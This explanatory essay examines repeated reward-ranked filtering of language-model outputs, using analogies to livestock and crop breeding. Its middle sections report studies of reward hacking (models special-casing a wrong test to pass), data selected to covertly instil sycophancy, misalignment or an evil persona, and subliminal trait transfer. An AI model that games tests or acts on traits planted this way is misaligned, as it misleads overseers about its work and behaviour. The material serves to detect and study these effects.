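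They also measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. Over the rounds, it rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*. Both can happen if, for example, a model starts with a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem on any try, and after training always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. Success in one try then doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, but success in 64 tries drops from nearly 100 to 60 per cent.

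To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the loop on a 7-billion-parameter model with two other verifiers (the models or labels that judge the answers). Success at large *k* did not fall when they filtered by the true answers, but it fell again when they used a 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier. Their explanation is that even a strong verifier accepts certain wrong answers, and training then concentrates the model's outputs on them.

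A verifier can also be uninformative from the first round. A 72-billion-parameter model answered 41 per cent of the questions on a factual test correctly, so its answers varied widely in quality, but filtering them by the model's own judgement raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that judging a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On the mathematics problems, combining two kinds of judgement often helped. For one small model, filtering by one kind raised accuracy by 5.3 points and by the other 2.8 points, while requiring answers to pass both raised it by 7.7 points.

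Wu, Li and Liu (*Progress or Regress?*, 2024) filtered by the true answers in every round and still reached a plateau. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the models' own correct answers to questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Accuracy generally levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. They then gave the problems that one model had learned to solve to its first-round version, which solved nearly all of them when allowed up to 64 tries. Training had mostly made correct answers more frequent, as selection on existing variation would.

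Both experiments used models much weaker than today's best, so newer models may plateau after a different number of rounds. The contrast between true labels and an imperfect verifier is more likely to hold for newer models, because it follows from which answers enter the training set.

### A diagnostic order

Before looking for a cause, the developer should check that the reward curve is flat. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and each model writes one answer to each of 2,000 test prompts, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 0.03. A true gain of 0.02 per round would be too small to detect between consecutive rounds, but the total gain would be clear after five rounds.

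**Reward variance within prompts** takes the least extra work to check, because the loop already produces the scores. If the spread has shrunk to a fraction of the base model's, the developer should look at where on the scale the scores fall. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models that scored answers from 1 to 10 gave 10 more often than any other score. On such a scale, answers that differ in quality can all get the top score.

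A wide spread of scores may be only scoring noise. When the scorer is a language model, the developer can check for this by having it score the same answers several times. If the scores for one answer vary as much as the scores for different answers, the filter is choosing at random.

**Success in *k* tries** requires true labels, or careful human judgements, for a few hundred prompts. If *c* of *N* answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that a random group of *k* contains at least one correct answer is 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*). With 4 correct answers out of 64, success in one try is 6 per cent and success in eight tries is 42 per cent. A large gap like this means that the model still writes some answers that are better than its average, but the filter isn't selecting them or training isn't making them more common. If the current model does worse than the base model at large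 *k*, the loop has lost correct answers that the base model could produce.

**Response to a reversed or changed reward.** The developer makes two copies of the current model, trains one for a round on the lowest-scoring answers, and trains the other as usual for comparison. The Illinois breeders likewise kept growing the high-protein line as a control for the lines in which they reversed selection. The test has worked well in maize, but applying it to language models is an extrapolation.

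A reversed reward can produce a large response even when the original reward produces almost none. Suppose 90 per cent of answers get the maximum score. Keeping the best of eight can raise that share by at most 10 points, while keeping the worst of eight lowers it by 47. Hill also notes that traits connected with fitness generally respond faster to downward selection than to upward selection, and making answers worse is probably easy too. A response to the reversed reward therefore shows that variation remains, but not that the model can still improve.

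| Likely cause | Reward spread within prompts | Many tries compared with one | Response to reversed reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better answers left | Small | Little better | Weak | Harder prompts, an earlier model, or stopping |
| Scores at the top of the scale | Small, near the maximum | Often much better | Strong | A finer scale |
| Another filter opposing the reward | Normal | Often much better | Strong | Changing the other filter |
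| Scorer unable to tell answers apart | Normal, but mostly noise | Often much better | Weak | A better scorer, or two combined |

A plateau can have more than one cause, so the table is only a starting point. A final check is to filter one round with a more reliable measure of the same quality, such as true labels. If the model improves, the original scorer was at least part of the problem.

### Traits that move while reward is flat

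The filter can still select for other traits after reward plateaus. Suppose the kept answers score 0.5 above average, but the fine-tuned model retains none of that advantage, perhaps because the high scores came from lucky guesses. The kept answers are also 6 words longer than average. Length is easier to learn, so the model's average answer grows by 4 words each round while its reward stays the same.

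Ties for the maximum score can produce larger changes, because the tie-breaking rule then decides which answer is kept. If the code keeps the shortest of four tied answers, and length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 words, the kept answers will be about 62 words shorter than average. Choosing among ties at random avoids this, but random drift and the fine-tuning itself can still change the model's writing.

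Wu and colleagues measured some of these side effects in one of their models. Over the rounds, its correct and incorrect answers both became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations they used, even though the filter used true labels. This loss of variety is compatible with the finding that true labels preserved success at large *k*, because a model can still solve a problem after losing all but one of its ways of solving it. Variety began to fall while accuracy was still rising, so this is not a clean example of a trait changing during a plateau.

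After repeated fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model also did worse on a separate set of unfamiliar algebra problems. A variant trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers did better on the algebra set overall, but the gap between its accuracy on the easiest and hardest problems widened, which the average score alone would not show.

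## Checking for changes outside the filtered outputs

A covariance forecast covers only traits that someone can label in the sampled answers. If no answer to a batch of recipe prompts mentions a goblin, the selection differential for goblin mentions is zero, and the developer forecasts no change. The fine-tuned model may still mention goblins more often, even in answers about tax, because fine-tuning on the recipe answers changes the weights that produce all its answers.

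### Pleiotropy and linkage

Genetic correlations have two main causes. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits, such as a pony's height and weight. In linkage, two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so a foal that inherits a variant of one usually inherits the neighbouring variant of the other. If a variant for height sits next to one for grey coats, a breeder who selects tall ponies may end up with a grey herd.

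Once selection stops, random mating gradually weakens a correlation due to linked variants. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, which sometimes separates the variants. If they are separated in a fraction *c* of eggs and sperm, each generation of random mating multiplies their association by 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.01, the association halves in about 69 generations. A correlation due to pleiotropy remains, because mating cannot separate the effects of a single gene.

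Two traits that occur in the same kept answers resemble linked genes. If the most thorough answers also open with a joke, fine-tuning teaches both traits, and their covariance is visible in the sampled answers. An editor could delete the jokes before training. Shared weights are more like pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. An adjustment that makes recipes livelier may also make tax advice livelier, even if the training set contains no tax advice to edit.

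To test whether a trait increases because of the kept answers or the shared weights, a developer can remove the trait from those answers and fine-tune a second copy of the model on the edited set. If the trait still increases, it can do so without appearing in the answers, which suggests that the shared weights are the cause.

### How one training step reaches other prompts

We can write the effect of shared weights as an extension of the selection differential. For each answer, let *g* be the gradient of its log-probability. It lists, for each weight, the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases.

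1. A small fine-tuning step moves the weights by *η* × (mean of *g* in the kept answers), where *η* is the learning rate.
2. Over all the answers the model could write to a prompt, weighted by their probabilities, the mean of *g* is zero. The probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some must lower others.
3. The step therefore equals *η* × *S*(*g*), where *S*(*g*) is the selection differential of *g*.
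4. Let *b* be any other behaviour, such as the probability of mentioning a goblin in an answer about tax, and let *h* be its gradient. Multiplying the step by *h* weight by weight and adding up the products gives the change in *b*:

Δ*b* ≈ *η* × *S*(*g*) · *h*

The change is positive if the adjustments that make high-scoring recipes more likely also, on balance, make goblins more likely in tax advice, even if no kept answer mentions a goblin. The formula holds only for small steps of plain gradient descent, and the developer has to choose *b* in advance.

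The second step assumes that the current model generated the answers from the training prompt at a temperature of 1. If the answers came from another model or another prompt, the mean of *g* is generally not zero, and fine-tuning pushes the model in some direction even without a filter.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal habit in ChatGPT spread beyond the prompts on which training had rewarded it. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

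The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff found it was concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

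Staff then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. A developer who thought to check for these words could have made the same comparison before training and forecast their rise in Nerdy responses.

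The same comparison could not have predicted the rise in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Training applied this reward only under that prompt, yet goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The absolute rise can still be much smaller when the proportion is equal. For example, a tenfold increase might take one rate from 1 to 10 per cent and another from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. But other responses outnumbered Nerdy ones by 39 to 1 and contained a third of all goblin mentions.

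Reusing the model's outputs as training data probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and some of those outputs become fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

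OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and other creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause of these mentions. It never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex.

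The case shows that a reward restricted to one setting can change a model's behaviour outside it, and that removing the setting may come too late to keep the habit out of the next model. It doesn't show that reward-ranked filtering alone would have spread the habit, because the case combined reinforcement learning with reuse of outputs, and OpenAI does not report how much each contributed.

### Traits that no single example shows

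Staff could find the goblins by searching the training data for a word. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, deliberately produced effects that such a search would miss. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from an ordinary preference dataset in which each prompt *p* has a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected response *r*⁻. A system prompt *s* describes the trait they want, such as a love of owls. Each pair gets the weight

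*w* = [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

where P is the probability that a scoring model assigns to a response. The weight measures how much the system prompt increases the model's preference for *r*⁺. Suppose two responses about budgeting have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the system prompt, and −41 and −43.5 with it. The difference grows from 2 to 2.5, so *w* is 0.5, even though neither response mentions an owl.

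Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, describes how the researchers divide each weight by the length of the responses, discard negative weights and keep the highest-scoring pairs. The researchers then train a model on those pairs without the system prompt, using DPO, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a talk by one of the researchers, describes tests on Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. For each trait, the researchers kept the tenth of the pairs that a model scored highest and removed any directly related to the trait. After training on pairs that never mentioned a chosen animal, models brought it up in answers to general-knowledge questions. One answer about personal finance warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Other selections made models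 reply in a foreign language after training only on English text, or take on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in models from different families than the scoring model.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the selection with a smaller scoring model. They chose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to encourage either sycophancy or misaligned behaviour, then trained five models on them. The trained models showed more of the target trait than both the original models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs, so preference training in general does not explain the result.

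The proposed explanation is that many weak correlations add up. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on the theory, Syla and Li (2026) represent each example and each trait as a direction in a space of about 10,000 dimensions. Two random directions typically have a correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. Suppose 25,000 selected examples, each of length 1, all have a component of 0.01 along the owl direction and are otherwise random. Their sum has a component of 250 along that direction and a combined length of about √25,000, or 158, across all the others. The correlation with the trait is 0.01 for one example but about 0.85 for the whole set. Real examples also share other directions, such as helpfulness, so the actual figure would be lower.

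Because the signal is in the sum of the examples, someone reading them one at a time can easily miss it, and so can a language model shown a small batch.

Reward models aren't designed to select examples this way, but their choices could correlate weakly with many traits. The risk may be smaller in reward-ranked filtering than in these experiments, because the developer fine-tunes only on the kept answers. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on such data, which tends to be less varied.

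*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the language model OLMo-3-7B became more sycophantic during training on neutral preference data, an effect nobody had deliberately introduced. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy made little difference, although the same approach worked for other behaviours. Logit-linear selection strengthened the effect on Tulu 2.5, but not meaningfully on this dataset. One possible reason is that the signal was spread fairly evenly across the data, in which case no filter on individual examples would remove it.

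### Subliminal learning

Logit-linear selection grew out of attempts to explain subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In their experiments, one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. A typical version has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
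3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the system prompt, and ask for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than before. Transfer works best when teacher and student come from the same model. In an example quoted in the Stanford slides, data from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5.

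In a plain reward-ranked filtering loop, the teacher and student are the same model, so the teacher has no hidden trait that the student lacks. The risk of passing on a hidden trait arises when a developer samples answers under a special system prompt and removes the prompt before training, or takes answers from a specialist version of the model. The mean of *g* is then no longer zero, and each answer can carry a little of the difference between teacher and student.

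Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Later experiments did produce it with full fine-tuning, using a tuned learning rate and far more data, so calling it a LoRA artifact seems too strong.

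The system prompt used in testing can affect how much of a trait change shows up. In one experiment, a student trained on data from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in training. The figure fell to 19.9 per cent under a different prompt and 12.9 per cent with none, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. A developer who tested only without a system prompt would have missed most of the effect.

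Hu and colleagues developed a way to look for hidden traits in the data itself. They keep the model's weights fixed and search for a system prompt that makes the dataset as probable as possible. They start with a "soft prompt", a list of numbers in place of words, and adjust it by gradient descent. They then ask the model to put this prompt into words, and they build up the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

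A search method that has the model describe a soft prompt was tested on number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the right animal. Seven search methods without this step never produced a prompt that named the animal in 20 runs each. The method also found the trait in datasets that had hardly changed the student, so a student's normal behaviour does not prove that its training data is free of the trait. In some of these cases, the student showed the trait when it was trained differently.

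The method also worked on most of the preference datasets, and it almost always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen pairs. But the tests mainly used datasets built to contain a hidden trait. The recovered prompts can include invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery, and a single prompt may capture only the most prominent effect. After reward-ranked filtering, that effect would probably be the improvement the developer wanted, so a weaker side effect could go unnoticed.

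### When the filter makes no mistakes

A perfect filter can still leave an unwanted trait in the parts of an answer it does not check. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one wrong test case. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception, which they counted as a hack. When the system prompt encouraged this, 28 per cent of the sampled answers were hacks.

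They drew ten answers per problem, selected for honesty and removed any remaining hacks. The final set had only 146 answers, so they could check it extensively by hand, and they found two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the system prompt.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. The selection differential for hacking was −28 points, so anyone forecasting from the sampled answers would have wrongly expected a decrease. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, hacking did fall, in line with such a forecast.

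The change of prompt seems to have caused the difference, at least partly through the written reasoning. Half of the kept answers discussed the test cases in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent noted that one test was wrong. The model may have learned to think about the tests without being told to, which sometimes led to a hack.

To see whether the effect was subliminal learning, the researchers trained other models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates. But in every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Since the effect transferred between models, it was probably not purely subliminal.

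Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains hacking in the leading models. They tested one type of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and did not try training on the final code without the reasoning. The experiment is most relevant to developers who change the prompt between sampling and training. In later work, Azarbal and others reverse the procedure to improve behaviour. They sample under prompts that discourage misconduct and train under more permissive ones.

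### Spread from one model to another

Filtering one language model's outputs may also change another model whose training data contains those outputs. Breeders face a similar problem when pollen drifts between plots, as may have happened in the Illinois maize lines.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied pairs of models that train partly on each other's curated output. In one experiment, one image model had a reward for warm colours and the other had a reward for cool colours. The researchers added 2,000 curated images per round to the warm model's training data, raising the curated share from 50 to 60 per cent.

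More curation for the warm model raised its reward when no more than 30 per cent of its generated images came from the cool model, but lowered it when the share was larger. When all the cool model's generated images came from the warm model, more curation for the warm model also tended to lower the cool model's reward.

Zhang and colleagues also give a worked example in which curation ends up lowering the trait it rewards. Curation initially raises a text model's rewarded trait by 1 unit and lowers a second trait by 1 unit. The text model exchanges data with an image model, and after all the feedback, the drop in the second trait lowers the rewarded trait by 1.5 units, for a net change of −0.5.

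With the numbers in this example, however, the two models would never settle at that result, because part of any deviation from it grows by about 64 per cent with each full exchange. A separate simulation supports the mechanism better. In that simulation, more curation for one model raised the other's reward when the two were weakly connected and lowered it when they were strongly connected.

Their last experiment shows how a test can miss such changes. It used two small language models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts. Each trained only on data from the other's task. Each model's reward barely changed on its own task but rose when it was tested on the other's texts. A developer who tested each model only on its original task would have concluded that training had done almost nothing.

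### Two checks after each round

The first check is to measure traits on prompts not used in training. New recipe questions show whether a change carries over to similar prompts, and questions about tax or grammar show whether it extends to unrelated ones. If the developer sampled or trained with a system prompt, each group of questions needs testing with and without it. The trained model and an unchanged copy of the old model should answer all the questions under the same sampling settings.

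Detecting a change in a rare trait requires many answers. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 1,000 and its frequency rises by 175 per cent, as that of "goblin" did in ChatGPT. Detecting that rise with 80 per cent power takes about 9,600 answers from each model. A script can easily count words in that many answers, but people could not read them all to check for changes in tone.

The second check is to fine-tune another copy of the old model on randomly chosen answers. For each prompt in the filtered training set, the developer picks one of the sampled answers at random, then trains with the same settings and for the same number of steps. Here is an invented result for the share of answers that contain a creature metaphor:

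| Model | Recipes (in training) | Tax (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Trained on random answers | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Trained on highest-scoring answers | 4.0% | 0.9% |

On tax questions, the share rose by 0.7 percentage points in the filtered model. It rose by 0.1 points in the model trained on randomly chosen answers, and that rise could come from the fine-tuning settings, a lowered temperature or a prompt that the developer dropped before training. The remaining 0.6 points are the estimated effect of choosing answers by reward. If both trained models had reached 0.9 per cent, changing the reward model would probably not have helped.

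When the filter keeps no answer for some prompts, the random set should leave out those prompts too. Otherwise, a difference between the two models could come from the mix of subjects in their prompts. Training a third copy on random answers to all the original prompts would show how much that mix contributes. Random choices also affect the results, so each training run should be repeated with several seeds.

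## Consulting the record of livestock and crop breeding

A developer who has run only a few rounds of filtering has little evidence about long-term side effects. Breeders have selected some farm animals for more than half a century and have also measured many traits they were not selecting for. Their records show which of these traits changed and whether anyone could have predicted the changes.

*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) is a good place to start, as it draws on more than 100 references about poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. But Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, so their review can't show how common such effects are. Forty harmful changes would be alarming if researchers had measured 50 traits, but much less so if they had measured 500. The review also includes some experiments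 that found no harm, and these deserve as much attention as the others.

### Milk yield, fertility and health

The average Dutch cow gave 4,029 kg of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 kg in 1996. Better feeding and management account for part of that rise, so national trends can't isolate the effects of breeding. Selection experiments can, because they keep unselected cows on the same farms. Rauw and colleagues list four that measured fertility:

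| Breed and number of records | Milk, selected and unselected cows | Fertility, selected and unselected cows |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein, 625 | 9,100 and 6,883 kg | No difference in the trend in days from calving to conception |
| Holstein, 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 kg | First heat 66 and 43 days after calving |
| Jersey, 1,056 | 6,594 and 5,528 kg | Conception 110 and 99 days after calving |
| Holstein, 187 | 5,454 and 4,944 kg in 26 weeks | 1.9 and 1.8 inseminations, not a significant difference |

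Two of the four studies found significantly worse fertility. In the smaller study, both groups ovulated about a month after calving, but the selected cows took 23 days longer to show visible signs of heat, a difference that a researcher measuring only ovulation would have missed.

Farm records cover many more cows but are harder to interpret, because farmers may watch their best milkers more closely, inseminate them later, give them more chances to conceive and cull them less often. In first-lactation cows, estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and calving interval range from 0.32 to 0.66, all unfavourable. Estimates for milk yield and the wait until first insemination range from 0.01 to 0.48.

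The health results are also mixed. One experiment compared 171 cows with high genetic potential for milk and 187 with low potential. Foot rot affected 9 per cent of the high-potential cows and 4 per cent of the low-potential cows, and digestive disorders affected 20 and 11 per cent respectively. The share of lactations with mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, was 2 percentage points higher in the high-potential group, but respiratory disease was no more common. After a further six and a half years of selection, 7 per cent of the selected line had joint or leg injuries, compared with 2 per cent of the comparison line.

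A 23-year experiment found no significant difference in udder swelling, difficult calvings or retained placentas. Genetic correlations from several other studies suggest that selection for milk yield increases mastitis and leg problems but reduces ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs. Some side effects were therefore probably beneficial.

The European Food Safety Authority concluded that long-term selection for milk yield is the major factor behind poor health and welfare in dairy cows, according to *Protection of Dairy Cattle in the EU*. Breeders were slow to respond. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge service, the fertility problem was recognised around 2000, and breeders then gave more weight to health and reproduction. One reason for the delay was that health traits were harder to measure. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the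 health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) notes that breeding programmes favoured traits that were easy to record, such as growth, and neglected health and welfare traits that were difficult or expensive to record.

### Immune function in fast-growing poultry

Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, grew about 10 g a day in 1960 and 45 g a day in 1996. Rauw and colleagues describe a comparison between a commercial strain from 1991 and a randomly bred strain from 1957. By 42 days of age, 9.7 per cent of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2 per cent of the randomly bred birds. A leg bone defect affected 47.5 per cent of the commercial birds and 1.2 per cent of the randomly bred birds. The two strains had different ancestors, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

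Researchers compared a line of turkeys selected for weight at 16 weeks with a randomly bred control line. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, 11.8 per cent of the heavy line died, compared with 1.6 per cent of the control line. When researchers exposed birds to Newcastle disease virus, 32.5 per cent of the heavy line and 15.8 per cent of the control line died.

van der Most, de Jong and colleagues (2011), in *Trade-off between growth and immune function*, pooled results from selected lines of poultry. Selection for growth had reduced immune function by 0.8 standard deviations. If immune scores follow a normal distribution, the average bird from a fast-growing line would score below about 79 per cent of the comparison birds. The result held up when they tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings.

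But the evidence comes from few populations. *Assessment of trade-offs between feed efficiency, growth-related traits, and immune activity* (Zerjal, Härtle and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data on growth came from 14 studies of only two chicken lines and one turkey line. Repeated studies of one line give a better estimate of how that line changed, but they are weak evidence of how another line would change.

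At least one comparison found no effect. In *Does selection for growth rate in broilers affect their resistance and tolerance*, faster- and slower-growing broilers did not differ in their ability to fight a gut parasite or to limit the damage it caused. The two types shared the same paternal lines, so they may have been too similar for a difference to appear.

### Temperament

Selection for production has made some animals calmer and others more aggressive. In *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, Rauw, Johnson and colleagues (2017) propose that efficient animals should be calm, since movement, fighting and fear all use energy that could go into growth. Several lines selected for feed efficiency fit this idea. Efficient hens were less active and less aggressive than inefficient ones. In tests with unfamiliar objects or situations, male pigs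 from an efficient line froze less often and made fewer attempts to escape.

Other programmes had the opposite result. Hens selected for egg production became more dominant and aggressive than unselected hens. Selection for lean growth in pigs favoured fearful, excitable animals, and turkeys selected for weight stayed motionless longer in a standard test of fear.

Part of the reason may be how breeders measured production. When breeders select the most productive individuals from hens living in groups, some of those hens may have produced more by keeping others away from food. This kind of selection has increased aggression and deaths and lowered the output of whole groups. Selecting for group output, which also aims to raise production, reduced feather pecking and fear instead.

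The 2017 review suggests that the outcome depends on the animals' genes and their social environment. This is plausible, but it lets the hypothesis fit either result, so a breeder could not have used the hypothesis to predict whether a new line would become calmer or more aggressive.

### The farm foxes

In the best-known experiment on temperament, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues in the Soviet Union selected silver foxes for tameness towards people. By generation 45, the foxes' blood levels of the stress hormone cortisol had fallen threefold at rest and fivefold under stress, according to Rauw and colleagues. Parts of the tame foxes' brains also had more serotonin, a chemical messenger with a role in impulsive aggression.

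These changes are closely related to the selected trait, since a fox that does not fear people should release less cortisol when handled. A more surprising claim is that tameness brings with it a "domestication syndrome" that includes floppy ears, patchy coats, altered skulls and higher fertility.

Much of the evidence for domestication syndrome comes from comparing domestic animals with their wild relatives. These comparisons can't isolate the effects of selection for tameness, because people also bred domestic animals for size, colour and food production. Even in a selection experiment, floppy ears count as a correlated response only if they become more common than in unselected animals from the same founders, because the founders may already have carried the trait or it may have spread by chance among a few parents.

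Rats selected for tameness had less corticosterone, a stress hormone, than rats selected for aggression. Without an unselected line, the comparison can't show whether selection lowered the tame rats' level, raised the aggressive rats' level, or did both. The hormone results support a link between fear and stress physiology, but a link between tameness and floppy ears needs more evidence.

### A side effect planned in advance

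In *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, Bodnar, Schroder and Scott (2016) predicted that selecting maize for brighter fluorescence in its kernels would also raise the amount of a storage protein called 27kDa gamma zein, and then tested the prediction. Their plants had an added gene for a fluorescent protein, which makes kernels glow green under blue light. They expected the zein to increase because the added gene had the same promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene's activity, as the plant's own gene for the zein.

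Researchers bred from the most fluorescent ears in two maize populations for three generations, and from random ears for comparison. Fluorescence ended 17 per cent higher than in the unselected plants in one population and 49 per cent higher in the other. The zein controlled by the same promoter as the added fluorescence gene was 14 and 31 per cent higher, respectively. It had also risen in kernels without the added gene, so selection had probably changed other genes that regulate the promoter.

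The forecast was right about the zein, but other proteins also changed. Of 17 other zeins, five increased and none decreased. The kernels contained about 11 per cent more nitrogen, an indicator of total protein, but germination and kernel weight did not change significantly. Each population had only one selected line and one unselected line, so random drift could explain some of the differences. Drift is a less likely explanation for the zein, which rose in both populations as predicted.

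The extra zein appeared in kernels without the fluorescent gene, much as ChatGPT's goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt. Bodnar and colleagues could predict their side effect because they knew which control the two genes shared, but developers seldom know which changes to a model's weights affect two behaviours at once.

### Resource allocation

Without such knowledge of the genes, breeders often turn to resource allocation theory, which is more general. It assumes that an animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so what goes into milk or muscle cannot also go into fertility, immune defence or repair. Suppose a hen takes in 100 units of energy, uses 60 to produce eggs and has 40 left for everything else. If selection raises the energy she uses for eggs to 70 units, she has only 30 left. But if she also eats more and takes in 110 units, she still has 40.

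Immune defence uses energy. Rauw (2012), in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, cites estimates that a fever raises energy production by 7 to 15 per cent for each degree Celsius. In one experiment, house sparrows' resting metabolism rose by 29 per cent after an injection that activated their immune systems.

Rauw also lists conditions under which no trade-off should appear. The two functions may not share an important resource, the resource may be plentiful, or the researcher may have measured a part of the immune system that the trade-off does not involve. For dairy cows, *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare* adds that better access to feed can help until resources become limited again. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute after the fact, because whether or not immune function declines, the result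 can be explained by assuming that resources were short or sufficient.

Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, tested the theory by looking directly at energy use. If the theory is right, animals selected for high production should use relatively less energy for self-maintenance, which includes tissue repair. The researchers collected studies that measured resting metabolism, a rough guide to this energy use, in animals with unlimited access to nutrient-rich feed.

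In 10 of 21 comparisons, fast- and slow-growing animals did not differ in how much energy they used for maintenance. Fast-growing poultry usually used less, as the theory predicts, but fast-growing pigs used more in all four studies. Among animals that differed in milk, egg or litter production, the more productive ones used more maintenance energy in five of six comparisons and about the same in the other. They seem to have eaten more and had a higher metabolism, instead of diverting energy from maintenance.

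A second prediction was that selecting animals for feed efficiency would harm their health or later reproduction, because they would use less energy for maintenance. The animals generally did use less, but Douhard and colleagues found no such harm overall. Two experiments on pigs found larger litters in the efficient lines, and eight tests of immune responses showed no clear link with maintenance energy. They conclude that side effects are much harder to predict than the energy theory implies.

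The test has weaknesses. The studies measured metabolism in different ways, and few followed animals into later life, when poor repair would do the most harm. Douhard and colleagues also suggest that animals could be short of time even when they have enough food. A hen cannot normally lay more than one egg a day, and high-yielding cows spend more time eating and less lying down.

### Whether a language model has a shared budget

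The resource argument can also be stated mathematically, without biology. Suppose an optimiser divides a fixed budget among several traits but is scored on only some of them.

1. Any unit of the budget that goes to an uncounted trait could go to a counted one instead.
2. If a counted trait always benefits from another unit, moving the unit raises the score.
3. At the highest possible score, every uncounted trait is therefore at its minimum.

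Suppose there are 100 units to divide between traits *a* and *b*, the true value is √*a* + √*b*, and the score counts only *a*. With 20 units on *a*, the true value is 13.4. Moving units from *b* to *a* raises both the score and the true value until the split is even, where the true value peaks at 14.1. Moving more units to *a* still raises the score but lowers the true value, to 12.6 with 90 units on *a* and 10.0 with all 100. Strong optimisation of the score is therefore harmful even though the score measures *a* perfectly.

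The conclusion fails if the uncounted trait supports the counted one, as when a sick hen stops laying, or if the budget can grow. Filtering may also stop far short of the extreme, because it can select only from answers the model writes.

A language model has at least one fixed total to divide among its possible answers to a prompt, because their probabilities must sum to 1. But this does not force a trade-off between any two traits. If the model writes more answers that are both accurate and polite, both traits increase.

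A length limit is a closer parallel to the hen's energy. If answers are limited to 200 words and the reward model gives higher scores to answers with more examples, extra examples may displace warnings. This applies only when answers approach the limit. A developer can test for it by raising the limit and checking whether the warnings return.

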